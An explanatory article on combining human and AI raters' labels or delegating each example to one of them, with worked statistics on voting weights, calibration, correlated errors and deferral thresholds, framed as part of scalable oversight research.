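# Combining AI raters with human raters: pooling their labels or choosing who rates each example

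## Human raters, AI raters and the two ways to use both

A rating is a judgement of a piece of AI output, recorded in a form that someone can count. A rater may mark a sentence as accurate or inaccurate, pick the better of two responses to a question, or score an answer against a list of criteria. The item being judged is called an *example*, and the judgement is called a *label*. Both people and AI raters now do this work. An AI rater is an AI model that judges another model's output. Engineers also call it an auto-rater, an autograder or an LLM judge, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

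*Hybridisation* covers any method that builds one set of labels from human and AI raters who work separately. In *combining*, both rate every example and a rule merges their labels. In *delegation*, which computer scientists also call routing or deferral, a procedure picks either the human or the AI rater for each example. The goal of both is *complementarity*, where humans and AI together are more accurate than either alone.

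Developers use ratings in training, evaluation and monitoring. In training, they adjust a model towards the outputs that raters preferred, so the model can learn mistakes that raters make consistently. In evaluation, they measure the model without changing it, for instance by the share of its factual statements that are true, so a bad rating distorts only the score. In monitoring, they watch a system while it works. In the research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, expects automated filters to do the early monitoring, with a person confirming before anyone takes a costly step.

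### How an AI rater produces a label and a confidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a fact-checking rater from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The rater is a version of Google's Gemini model trained to check single sentences from chatbot responses. It splits a sentence into its factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects verbatim quotes, explains what the quotes imply and rates each claim. The sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

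Such a model can give different verdicts on different runs, so the team ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out the runs that failed an automatic format check (about 33 survived on average) and took the most common verdict as the label. The share of surviving runs that agreed with the label served as the *confidence*, an estimate of how likely the label is to be right. For example, if 31 of 33 runs end in "accurate", the confidence is 94%; if only 19 do, it is 58%. With two possible verdicts the share cannot fall below half, so a confidence near 50% means that the runs were almost evenly split.

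The alternative is to have the model state its confidence as a number. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 20 responses per question from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, each with a stated confidence between 0 and 1. They averaged the stated confidences of the responses that gave the winning answer, and compared the result with a confidence computed from agreement among the responses. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so for those questions they grouped responses by meaning and computed confidence as 1 − *H*, where *H* is the entropy of the groups (a measure of how scattered the responses are), scaled to between 0 and 1, so that 20 responses with the same meaning give a confidence of 1.

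Stated confidence did better in their test, with a Brier score of 0.174 after a statistical correction. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that always stated 0.5 would score 0.25. But agreement worked well for Jain and colleagues, so the better method probably depends on the model and the task.

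### Reference labels, majority votes and calibration

Raters are scored against a *reference label*, or golden label, which is treated as correct. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot why some lakes are green. The chatbot names phosphorus and nitrogen as the main cause of algal blooms and adds, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three people specially trained in fact-checking rated each such sentence, and the verdict of at least two became the reference label, in this case "accurate".

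That step discards dissenting votes. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives the example of comments that some people find toxic and others do not, where benchmark builders often keep only the most popular label. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with a small panel. Treating that agreement as correctness is a much larger assumption for toxicity than for fertiliser and algae.

Majority voting also helps ordinary raters. The paid online raters whom Jain and colleagues recruited were right 75.1% of the time individually, while the majority for each sentence, based on an average of 5.5 ratings, was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters each had a 75% chance of being right on every sentence and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain over individual raters was about a third as large as this would predict, which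 suggests that people tend to get the same sentences wrong, and that extra votes help little on those sentences.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If an AI rater gives 100 ratings at 80% confidence, it is well calibrated at that level when about 80 are right and overconfident when only 60 are. Developers can correct a rater's confidence using examples with known reference labels. Xu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with an estimate of the accuracy observed near it and never reverses the order of two confidences.

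Good calibration is not enough for delegation, though. An AI rater that is right on 70% of examples and reports 70% confidence on every one would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help decide which examples to give to a person.

### How good AI raters are now

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested five ways of getting language models to score open-ended answers, using four sets of answers that experts had already graded. The simplest way, which gives the model a single scoring guide, worked best. In several cases it matched or beat non-expert human graders while taking less than a thousandth of the time and money.

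Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with majority votes from paid online participants on 952 test items. The model was right on 68.9% and the people on 49.9%. The lead varied a good deal:

| Test | People (majority) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (a mixed collection of tasks) | 29.7% | 61.6% |
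| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (spotting deception) | 83.3% | 81.7% |

People scored higher than GPT-5-mini only on Hidden Agenda, by one item out of 60. Many of the other items involve answering a question rather than judging another model's answer, so the scores measure rating ability only indirectly. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, and a stronger one would probably have led by more.

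These averages don't show whether people still add anything. A rater who is worse overall can be right on some examples that the better rater gets wrong, and a method that finds or corrects those examples will beat both raters. Jain and colleagues got 89.3% accuracy from delegation, slightly more than the 87.7% from their AI rater alone.

### One sentence through both designs

The sentence about algae has the reference label "accurate". If one person and one AI rater are available, combining has both of them rate it. A simple rule turns each rating into a chance that the sentence is accurate and averages the two. An AI label of "accurate" at 58% confidence counts as 58%, and a person's label of "inaccurate" at 55% confidence counts as 45%. The average is 51.5%, so the merged label is "accurate".

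Under delegation the AI rater goes first, and a threshold of, say, 70% decides what happens next. Examples at or below the threshold form the *low-confidence slice*, which goes to people. At 58% the sentence falls in that slice, so the person's label stands and the AI label drops out. The result is "inaccurate", which is wrong. Other invented ratings of the same sentence turn out differently:

| AI rater | Person | Average chance of "accurate" | Combining | Delegation |
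|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, 58% | Inaccurate, 55% | 51.5% | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| Inaccurate, 94% | Accurate, 99% | 52.5% | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| Accurate, 94% | Inaccurate, 99% | 47.5% | Inaccurate | Accurate |

When the AI rater is confidently wrong, combining gives a person the chance to overturn its label, whereas under delegation no person sees the sentence. But combining also lets in a person's confident mistakes, which delegation would keep out. Measurements are needed to find how often each case arises and to choose a rule for combining labels, since a plain average is only one of several.

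### Why rater assistance is different

In both designs, the human rates without seeing anything from the AI rater. In *rater assistance*, the human first sees material from an AI, such as search results, quotes, an explanation or a verdict, and then gives the only label used.

In an early experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models*, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. But assisted raters may improve on average and still do worse than they would have done alone on the examples where the AI is wrong, as Bridgers (2024) described in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on DeepMind's work. This is called *over-reliance*, and several experiments have found it. It also makes the raters' errors more like the AI's, and hybridisation depends on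 those errors being different. Some systems use delegation to choose which examples people rate and assistance to help people rate them.

### What each design asks of people

Combining requires people to rate every example. They don't have to judge whether the AI rater is any good, because the merging rule accounts for that, but rating everything takes a lot of time. The raters whom Jain and colleagues first recruited rated about 25 sentences an hour, so five ratings on each of the study's 1,918 sentences would take about 380 hours. A delegation procedure that sent 15% of the sentences to people would cut this to about 57 hours. The true saving would probably be smaller, because sentences that an AI rater is unsure about tend to be harder for people too.

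Choosing one rater per example requires a rule for who rates. A threshold on the AI rater's confidence can be applied before any person starts work, but it is only as good as that confidence measure. Xu and colleagues also tried a rule that takes whichever label has the higher confidence, the person's or the model's. Although this rule uses only one rater's label per example, it needs the person's rating first, so it takes as much human work as combining the labels. With rater assistance, each person must also decide how far to trust the AI's output on each example.

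### Where the idea came from

Averaging raters and deferring to experts are both older than chatbots. Their place in AI safety owes much to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a DeepMind post of 24 December 2024 that shares its main title with the 2025 paper. The post named hybridisation and rater assistance as two promising ways to improve oversight. It addressed how people can keep supervising AI systems that become more capable than they are, which researchers call scalable or amplified oversight. In a July 2024 talk, Bridgers had used hybridising to mean switching between kinds of assistance according to the model's confidence. The post widened the term to cover human and AI ratings made separately.

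A commenter on the post, Charlie, also objected to keeping people in the process at all. Bridgers and colleagues had argued that humans are by definition the more accurate judges of human values. Charlie replied that people contradict themselves, and that an AI able to predict a human review committee's decision could make convening the committee unnecessary. Bridgers conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word and that people are better described as the source of information about their values. She then asked how anyone would know the prediction was right without some human input to check it. That is a good answer for ratings that depend on values, though it may require far fewer human ratings than developers collect now. It does little to support human ratings of fact. Whether algae feed on phosphorus does not depend on what people want, so the case for human raters on such questions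 has to rest on their measured accuracy.

AISI's cognitive science agenda covers the ways human raters mislead the models that learn from them. In it, AISI asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident raters or by pooling several people's ratings, and refers readers to the DeepMind post for rater assistance and hybridisation.

In 2026 former members of DeepMind's alignment and human data teams founded Sampura Research, a non-profit in London, to work on the problem full time. It studies what it calls "judges", the human, AI or hybrid systems that assess a model's behaviour. Its recruitment notice, *Founding Member of Technical Staff*, lists learning to defer (training the procedure that decides who rates) and human assistance among the organisation's methods, and describes plans for a public leaderboard of judges across safety-related tasks. The philanthropic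 funder Coefficient Giving backs Sampura with a grant that Sampura puts at $11 million, $4 million of it pledged for later. Sampura plans to spend about $1 million a quarter on computing and human data.

Rishub Jain, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, is a co-founder. According to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, the modest gain over AI alone had discouraged some of his colleagues at DeepMind, but he thought the work had barely begun. He and his co-founder Joshua Jacob accept that AI may eventually be the best judge of AI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts the plan because she thinks the industry relies too heavily on general benchmarks. She wants tests built around particular uses. The scores that Xu and colleagues collected give her view some support, since replacing the model with people would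 have lost no right answers on Hidden Agenda but about half of them on BIG-Bench.

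## Theory of combining a human and an AI rating of the same example

The simplest combining rule counts votes. Better rules also use each rater's accuracy, the kinds of mistake each tends to make and the AI rater's confidence on that example. In their basic form, all these rules assume that raters err independently, meaning that among examples with the same true label, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely.

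### Counting and weighting votes

The case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) restates his result: if voters choose independently between two options, and each is right more often than not, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

A majority vote between one person and one AI rater ties when they disagree. Adding more people can break the tie, but the vote still counts a person who is right 75% of the time the same as an AI rater that is right 88% of the time. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that equal votes are best when all raters are equally accurate. When their accuracy differs, the best weight for a rater of accuracy *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in 1982.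 It assumes that raters err independently and that the two labels are equally common, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) explains.

The proof compares the probability of the votes under each possible true label. If the true label is "accurate", this probability is the product of *p* for each rater who voted "accurate" and 1 − *p* for each rater who didn't. The same calculation gives the probability if the true label is "inaccurate", and the chosen label is the one with the larger probability. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives a weighted vote.

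In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater's accuracy of 87.7% gives odds of 7.1 to 1 that its label is correct, and an individual person's 75.1% gives odds of 3.0 to 1. The combined label would therefore match the AI rater's if one person disagreed with it, but not if two people both chose the same different label, since 3.0 × 3.0 is more than 7.1.

These weights depend on estimates of each rater's accuracy. A person who gets all five test examples right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight. For small tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a weight that is always finite, the estimated accuracy minus one half, but it can't take full advantage of a single outstanding rater.

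Weighting two raters' votes by their accuracy always returns the more accurate rater's label. If the raters agree, the merged label is the one they both gave, and if they disagree, the rule picks the more accurate rater's label. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that for accuracies *p*₁ > *p*₂, the vote is right with probability *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), which equals *p*₁. A developer who has one human label and one AI label for each example, and knows only the two overall accuracies, therefore gains nothing from the human labels if the AI is more accurate. A useful rule needs more raters, or information that changes from one example to the next.

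### Estimating error rates without reference labels

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a rater tends to make. For example, a strict fact-checker may reject many accurate sentences but almost never pass a false one. A *confusion matrix* shows how often the rater gives each possible label for each true label.

Estimating the matrix is easy with reference labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do it without them. Their problem was the patient record, where staff make errors of measurement and nobody knows the patient's "true" response. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the manual page for a software version of the model, describes two alternating steps:

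1. Take the current error rates as correct, and work out the probability of each true label for every example.
2. Take those probabilities as correct, and work out every rater's confusion matrix again.

The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", can start from a majority vote and repeats until its estimates stop changing. A rater who often agrees with the current consensus gets more weight, which then shifts the consensus.

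Yes-or-no labels from one person and one AI rater are not enough on their own to estimate each rater's error rates. The model has five unknowns: how common yes is as the correct label, and two error rates for each rater. The labels provide only three independent numbers, because there are four possible pairs of labels and their shares must add up to one. With a third rater, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

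The method also easily goes wrong when raters make the same mistakes, because it infers the correct label only from their agreement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine AI models that judged how one sentence relates to another. On one set of sentences, it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote.

### Using the AI rater's confidence on each example

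An AI rater can supply a probability with every label, whereas a person often supplies only the label. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, designed a rule for this case. If the human gives label *i*, the probability that the true label is *j* is

φ(*i*, *j*) × *m*(*j*), divided by the sum of the same product over all labels.

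Here *m*(*j*) is the AI's calibrated probability for label *j*, and φ(*i*, *j*), an entry in the human's confusion matrix, is how often that human says *i* when the true label is *j*.

Suppose a person correctly marks 90% of accurate sentences as accurate and 60% of inaccurate ones as inaccurate. The AI rater gives a sentence an 80% chance of being accurate, but the person marks it inaccurate. Multiplying the chance of that mark by the AI's probability gives 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 for "accurate" and 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 for "inaccurate". The sentence therefore has a 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12) = 40% chance of being accurate, so the person's rating overturns the AI's. The person's rating is strong evidence because they rarely mark an accurate sentence as inaccurate. If they were 75% accurate on both kinds of sentence, the chance would be 57%, and the AI's rating would stand.

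A matrix for ten labels has a hundred entries, but Kerrigan and colleagues found that ten examples with reference labels were enough to fit a useful rule. Their initial guess was that the person is about as accurate as the AI model was on its training data, with mistakes spread evenly. They then adjusted this guess using the examples. They also corrected the model's confidence using temperature scaling, a method that fits a single number.

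In one test on small photographs, individual people were wrong 4.6% of the time and the model 6.1%. Combining the two reduced the error rate to 2.8%, but it rose to 4.7% when the combination used only the model's labels and not its probabilities. So nearly all the gain came from the probabilities, which showed how uncertain each of the model's labels was.

Calibration matters for the same reason. Kerrigan and colleagues held a model's labels fixed and changed only its confidence. The combination's error rate moved towards the model's own as the model became overconfident, because no human could outweigh it, and towards the human's as the model became underconfident. They also built a version that needs no reference labels, but it needs more human labels to do well. It extends the Dawid–Skene model by estimating how to calibrate the AI instead of estimating a confusion matrix for it.

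### The odds formula

With two possible labels, and people who are equally accurate on both, the rule reduces to multiplication. Let *c* be the AI rater's calibrated confidence in its label and *h* the accuracy of each human. If their errors are independent,

odds that the AI is right = *c*/(1 − *c*) × [*h*/(1 − *h*)]^(number who agree − number who dissent).

Each person who agrees with the AI multiplies the odds that its label is correct by *h*/(1 − *h*), and each person who disagrees divides the odds by the same amount. The probability that the AI's label is correct is the final odds divided by one plus those odds. The combined label is the AI's if that probability is above one half.

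Suppose *h* is 0.75, about the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' individual raters. Each person's rating then multiplies the odds in favor of their chosen label by 3. The figures below come from the formula, not from an experiment.

| AI confidence | Human ratings | Odds that the AI is right | Probability | Merged label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | One dissents | 1.63 ÷ 3 = 0.54 | 0.35 | Human's |
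| 0.90 | One dissents | 9 ÷ 3 = 3 | 0.75 | AI's |
| 0.90 | Two dissent | 9 ÷ 9 = 1 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 0.90 | Three dissent | 9 ÷ 27 = 0.33 | 0.25 | Humans' |
| 0.99 | Three dissent | 99 ÷ 27 = 3.67 | 0.79 | AI's |

A plain average of the four probabilities would choose the humans' label in the last row, because it gives the AI's label only 43.5%. Averaging treats 99% as only slightly stronger than 90%, although the odds at 99% are eleven times as high.

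With one person and one AI rater, the average and the odds formula always pick the same label, that of the rater with the higher probability of being right. The merged labels can still be more accurate than either rater's. For example, an AI might be right 95% of the time on half the examples and 60% on the rest, with confidence scores that match, for an overall accuracy of 77.5%. A person who is right 75% of the time throughout would overturn the AI's label only in the weaker half, and the merged labels would be right 85% of the time. A threshold rule that sent only the weaker half to the person would produce the same labels. Combining is more accurate than a threshold only if human ratings can also change the label where the AI is confident, either because several people rate each example or because some human ratings are much more reliable than others.

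Three people per example can do this at *c* = 0.90. Out of 1,000 examples, the AI is right on 900. All three people wrongly disagree with it on about 14 of those (0.25³ × 900). On the 100 it gets wrong, all three correctly disagree on about 42 (0.75³ × 100). Overruling the AI when all three people disagree with it therefore adds a net 28 right answers and raises accuracy from 90% to 92.8%.

This takes three human labels on every example, or about 107 labels for each extra right answer. Asking people one at a time, and stopping as soon as someone agrees with the AI, would give the same merged labels with an average of 1.4 human labels per example. Even then, each human label adds much more accuracy where the AI is unsure. At *c* = 0.62, one human label per example raises accuracy from 62% to 75%, which is about 8 labels for each extra right answer.

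### How far apart the raters' accuracies may be

An ideal rule for combining ratings never does worse with an extra rater, because it can give a useless rater no weight. A stricter test is whether a person adds more than a second AI rater would. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) applies this test by counting a human–AI pair as complementary only if it is more accurate than both a pair of humans and a pair of AI models.

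In Steyvers and colleagues' model, each rater has a hidden score for every possible label. The score tends to be higher for the true label but includes random noise. The noise of two raters can be correlated, so that an image that misleads one tends to mislead the other. The model yields a formula for the accuracy of any pair, based on each rater's strength and these correlations.

The formula can be applied to two labels with the correlations used for the predictions, 0.33 between a human and an AI and 0.71 between two AIs. If an AI rater is right 90% of the time, adding a second, equally accurate AI would raise accuracy to 91.7%, while adding a person who is right 75% of the time would raise it to only 90.5%. The person would have to be right about 82% of the time to be the better addition. If human and AI noise were uncorrelated, the person who is right 75% of the time would raise accuracy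 to 92.6%, and anyone above about 70% would be a better addition than the second AI. The correlation between human and AI noise therefore reduces how much less accurate than the AI a person can be, and still be the better addition, from about 20 percentage points to about 8.

To test the model, Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people and five image-recognition models classify 4,800 distorted photographs. Human–AI pairs did best only when the human and the AI had similar accuracy, within what they call a relatively narrow band. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between humans and AI models, about 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models. Those models are far weaker than current ones, and the task was naming objects, so the width of the band may not carry over to rating text, but the reasoning about accuracy gaps and correlation should.

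They also measured how much each kind of information improved the accuracy of a human–AI pair. On photographs with the second-highest level of distortion, combining labels alone gave 76.9% accuracy. Adding the AI's confidence, the person's confidence (low, medium or high) and a correction for each rater's typical mistakes raised this to 85.0%. Leaving out the AI's confidence lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and leaving out the person's lowered it by 0.6. The gain from the person's confidence is small, but reporting it takes a rater almost no time. It also allows human ratings to have different weights on different examples, which isn't possible when they are all assigned a fixed accuracy of 75%.

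### What shared errors do to the odds

The odds formula fails when people tend to be wrong on the same examples as the AI. People are then less able to correct the AI's mistakes. For example, if the AI is 90% accurate, the person is 75% accurate, and the correlation between "the AI is right" and "this person is right" is 0.3, the person is right on 79% of the examples that the AI gets right but only 36% of those that it gets wrong.

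If nothing else links the three people's errors, the AI is now right with probability 0.63 when all three disagree with it, compared with 0.25 under the formula. A developer who trusted the formula would overturn the AI in these cases and usually be wrong. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 89.7% instead of rising to the predicted 92.8%. Overturning the AI stops improving accuracy once the correlation reaches about 0.23.

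A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. *Can You Trust What You See* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between humans and any one model was 0.26 to 0.34. These figures cover easy and hard images together, but the formula uses the correlation among examples to which the AI gives the same confidence. That correlation is probably lower, because a good confidence score already reflects some of the difficulty that people and the AI share.

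Overriding an unsure AI is safer. At *c* = 0.62, the merged label is simply the person's, so it is right 75% of the time whatever the correlation. The risk is that people are less than 75% accurate on those examples, because whatever confuses the AI confuses them too. Kerrigan and colleagues found signs of this in their data. Once they took the true label into account, human and AI labels were almost unrelated on clear photographs, but the dependence grew steadily as the images became more distorted.

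People also share errors with one another. If three people always gave the same label, their unanimous dissent would count for a factor of 3 instead of 27, and the AI would keep its label at 0.90. In-between cases need a measure of how many independent votes a group is worth. For *n* raters whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the usual measure is

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

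Three people with a correlation of 0.3 between them count as 1.9 independent votes. As a rough guide, they divide the AI's odds by 3^1.9, or about 8, which is slightly too little to overturn odds of 9.

### Why several copies of one AI add little

As a group of raters grows, its number of effective votes approaches a maximum of 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between raters. If *r* is 0.5, a group of any size is equivalent to at most two independent raters.

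Kohli's nine AI raters came from seven model families, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth 2.2 independent votes, and the first five supplied 90% of that. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Having the models reason step by step before answering made the problem slightly worse.

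Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Using models from different developers didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of Google's models with one another. Adding a second copy of one small model, identical except for the random seed in its training, added just 0.11 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found higher correlations among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models.

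The odds formula gives too much confidence when repeated runs of one AI are counted as separate raters. Suppose three runs all label an example "accurate" with confidence 0.62. Multiplying their odds gives 4.3, or a confidence of 0.81, and a person who disagrees can no longer overturn the label. But the runs are nearly copies of one another, so the true chance that the label is right may still be about 62%. Repeated runs should therefore enter the formula as a single calibrated confidence.

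A person is usually a more independent second rater than another AI. In *Can You Trust What You See*, the four AI models' correlations with one another were 0.66 to 0.84. A second AI that correlates with the first at 0.75 adds 0.14 effective votes, while a person who correlates with it at 0.30 adds 0.54. This calculation ignores accuracy, and the formula from Steyvers and colleagues shows that a much less accurate person can still be the worse choice. Kohli also found people to be more independent, with ten human labels worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but that method overstates their independence. The reference label was the majority verdict of the same pool of annotators, so by construction a majority of them could never be wrong together.

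Some rules are meant to correct for shared errors. *CARE* (2026) models hidden causes that sway all AI raters, such as a liking for long or formal answers. Kohli doubts that any reweighting can recover a viewpoint that none of the raters has, and weighting by accuracy produced small gains in those tests, which supports this. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which errors the raters share, then choosing the voting rule based on the results.

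The same approach can replace the independence assumption in the odds formula. A developer can take examples with reference labels and count how often the AI is right when all three people disagree with it. Rare patterns require many reference labels. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, all three people disagree with the AI on only 1.3% of examples at *c* = 0.90, so 1,000 reference labels at that confidence would yield about 13 cases for estimating how often the AI is right.

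## Theory of choosing who rates each example

Handing an example to a person instead of the AI rater changes the result only when one of them is right and the other wrong. Added up over all the examples that people receive, this gives an identity:

gain over AI alone = share delegated × (human accuracy on that share − AI accuracy on that share).

Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 of their 1,918 sentences (14.6%) on which the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those sentences, the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, a difference of 10.8 points. Using the human labels for that 14.6% of sentences therefore raised accuracy across the whole set by 1.6 points (14.6% × 10.8), from 87.7% to 89.3%.

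Overall human accuracy doesn't appear in the identity, and it predicts the gain poorly. The human majority was right on 80.6% of all the sentences. A developer who assumed the same accuracy on the delegated sentences would have predicted a gain of 2.9 points, nearly twice the actual gain.

### When to ask the person

Let *c* be the AI's chance of being right on an example and *h* the person's chance on the same example. Handing it over changes the chance of a right label by *h* − *c*. If a human label has a price *k*, measured as a fraction of what a right label is worth, then delegation pays when

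*c* < *h* − *k*.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that this rule minimises errors when human labels are free, and its framework can also include the cost of a human label. If a human label costs 20 pence and a right label is worth £2 more than a wrong one, *k* is 0.1, and a person who is right 75% of the time should get only the examples on which the AI's chance of being right is below 65%.

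Each extra correct label can take a lot of human work. Jain and colleagues' 280 sentences took about 1,540 human ratings, at the study's average of 5.5 per sentence, and yielded about 30 extra correct labels. That is roughly 50 ratings, or two hours of work, per extra correct label.

### When delegation and combining give the same labels

Suppose one person chooses between two labels, is right with the same probability *h* on every example, and errs independently of the AI. The odds formula then gives the label of whichever rater is more likely to be right, which is the person when *c* is below *h* and the AI when *c* is above it. Human labels have no effect when *c* is above *h*, so asking the person only when *c* is below *h* gives the same final labels.

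Many human ratings can be wasted. Jain and colleagues' AI rater had a confidence of 0.75 or lower on 611 of 1,918 sentences. If a person with a constant accuracy of 75% rated every sentence, their ratings of the other 1,307 could not change any labels.

When there are two possible labels and one person, using the person's label whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold does as well as combining the labels, even if the AI and the person tend to make the same errors. Any sensible rule either follows the person or keeps the AI's label on each example, and the better choice is whichever is right more often on examples of that kind. Shared errors make the person less accurate where the AI is unsure, so the threshold should be lower.

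The equivalence no longer holds with several people, because the size of their majority is useful information that a choice between "the people" and "the AI" ignores. The table shows the accuracy of each design when three people rate independently and each is right 75% of the time. Their majority is right 84.4% of the time, and delegation uses either that majority or the AI, whichever is more accurate.

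| AI confidence | Delegation | Combining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| 0.80 | 84.4% | 87.2% |
| 0.85 | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.97 | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Combining the labels does better than using the humans or the AI alone only when the AI's accuracy is between 0.75 and about 0.96. Below that range the human majority always decides the combined label, and above it the AI does, even when all three humans disagree with it.

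It can also fail when human skill varies from one example to the next. For instance, a person might be right on 95% of one half of the examples and 55% of the other half, and be able to tell after rating an example which half it belongs to. The AI is right on 85% of both halves. A procedure that uses only the person's average accuracy of 75% never delegates to them, so accuracy stays at 85%. Combining uses the person's labels on the half they rate well and the AI's on the other, and reaches 90%. But if some feature of the examples shows which half they belong to, delegation also reaches 90%, with half as many human labels. Much of the work on learned delegation looks for such features.

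When there are more than two possible labels, a person's label can change the combined answer even if the AI is more accurate than they are. Suppose the task is to pick the best of four responses, and the AI gives them chances of 70%, 28%, 1% and 1% of being the best. The person is right 60% of the time and spreads their mistakes evenly, so they pick each wrong response 13.3% of the time. If they pick the AI's second choice, it becomes more likely to be the best than the AI's first choice, because 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.168 is greater than 0.70 × 0.133 = 0.093. If they pick any other response, the AI's first choice stands. Combining the two raters gives the right answer on 77.5% of such examples, compared with 70% for the AI alone.

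### Rejection by confidence

The simplest delegation procedure uses only the AI's confidence. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the model to Chow, who in 1970 studied classifiers that may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least 1 minus the penalty for declining. When a person rates the examples the AI declines, that penalty is 1 − *h* + *k*, where 1 − *h* is the chance that the person is wrong and *k* is the penalty for asking. The threshold is then *h* − *k*, the same as before.

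*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each label. For example, a fact-checking rater that is overconfident only in its "accurate" verdicts could have a higher threshold for them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that costs are often hard to state, for example when an autopilot disengages. They let the user set a tolerable error rate instead. Their algorithm sorts labelled examples by confidence and searches for the threshold that keeps the most examples while holding the error rate on them below the target, with a stated probability. On a standard set of small photographs, a network with an accuracy of about 93.5% could keep 78.6% of the images at a target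 error of 1%, and the measured error on those images was 0.9%.

That error rate excludes the rejected images. The published figures imply that the network was wrong on about 27% of them, so a person would have to be right on more than 73% of them to improve on the network alone. A guarantee about the examples the AI keeps is useful, but it doesn't show that giving the rest to people improves accuracy.

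*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set a threshold. A developer can set a maximum error rate and have the AI rate as many examples as that allows, or set the share of examples the AI must rate and minimise its errors on that share. The second way also fixes how many examples people rate. If people can rate 1,000 examples this week, the developer can set a confidence threshold that gives them the 1,000 on which the AI is least confident.

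Human labels add the most right answers when they go to the examples where people's accuracy most exceeds the AI's, which may not be the ones where the AI is least confident. Suppose the AI is right on 50% of one batch of 100 examples and people on 55%, while on a second batch the AI is right on 70% and people on 90%. With a budget of 100 human labels, using a confidence threshold would send people the first batch and gain 5 right answers. Sorting by *h* − *c* would send them the second and gain 20. This sorting requires an estimate of human accuracy for each example, which Raghu and colleagues built in a 2019 paper on triage and human effort. As Mozannar and Sontag describe the method, it trains a classifier without regard to the expert, estimates how uncertain the classifier and the expert each are on every example, and defers to whichever is more certain.

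### Calibration and discrimination

Delegation depends on *discrimination*, the degree to which a rater's confidence is higher on right ratings than on wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a well-calibrated rater may report the same confidence on every example. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right rating has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If a rater is right on 95% of one half of its examples and 60% of the other, and reports those percentages as its confidence, its AUROC is 0.75.

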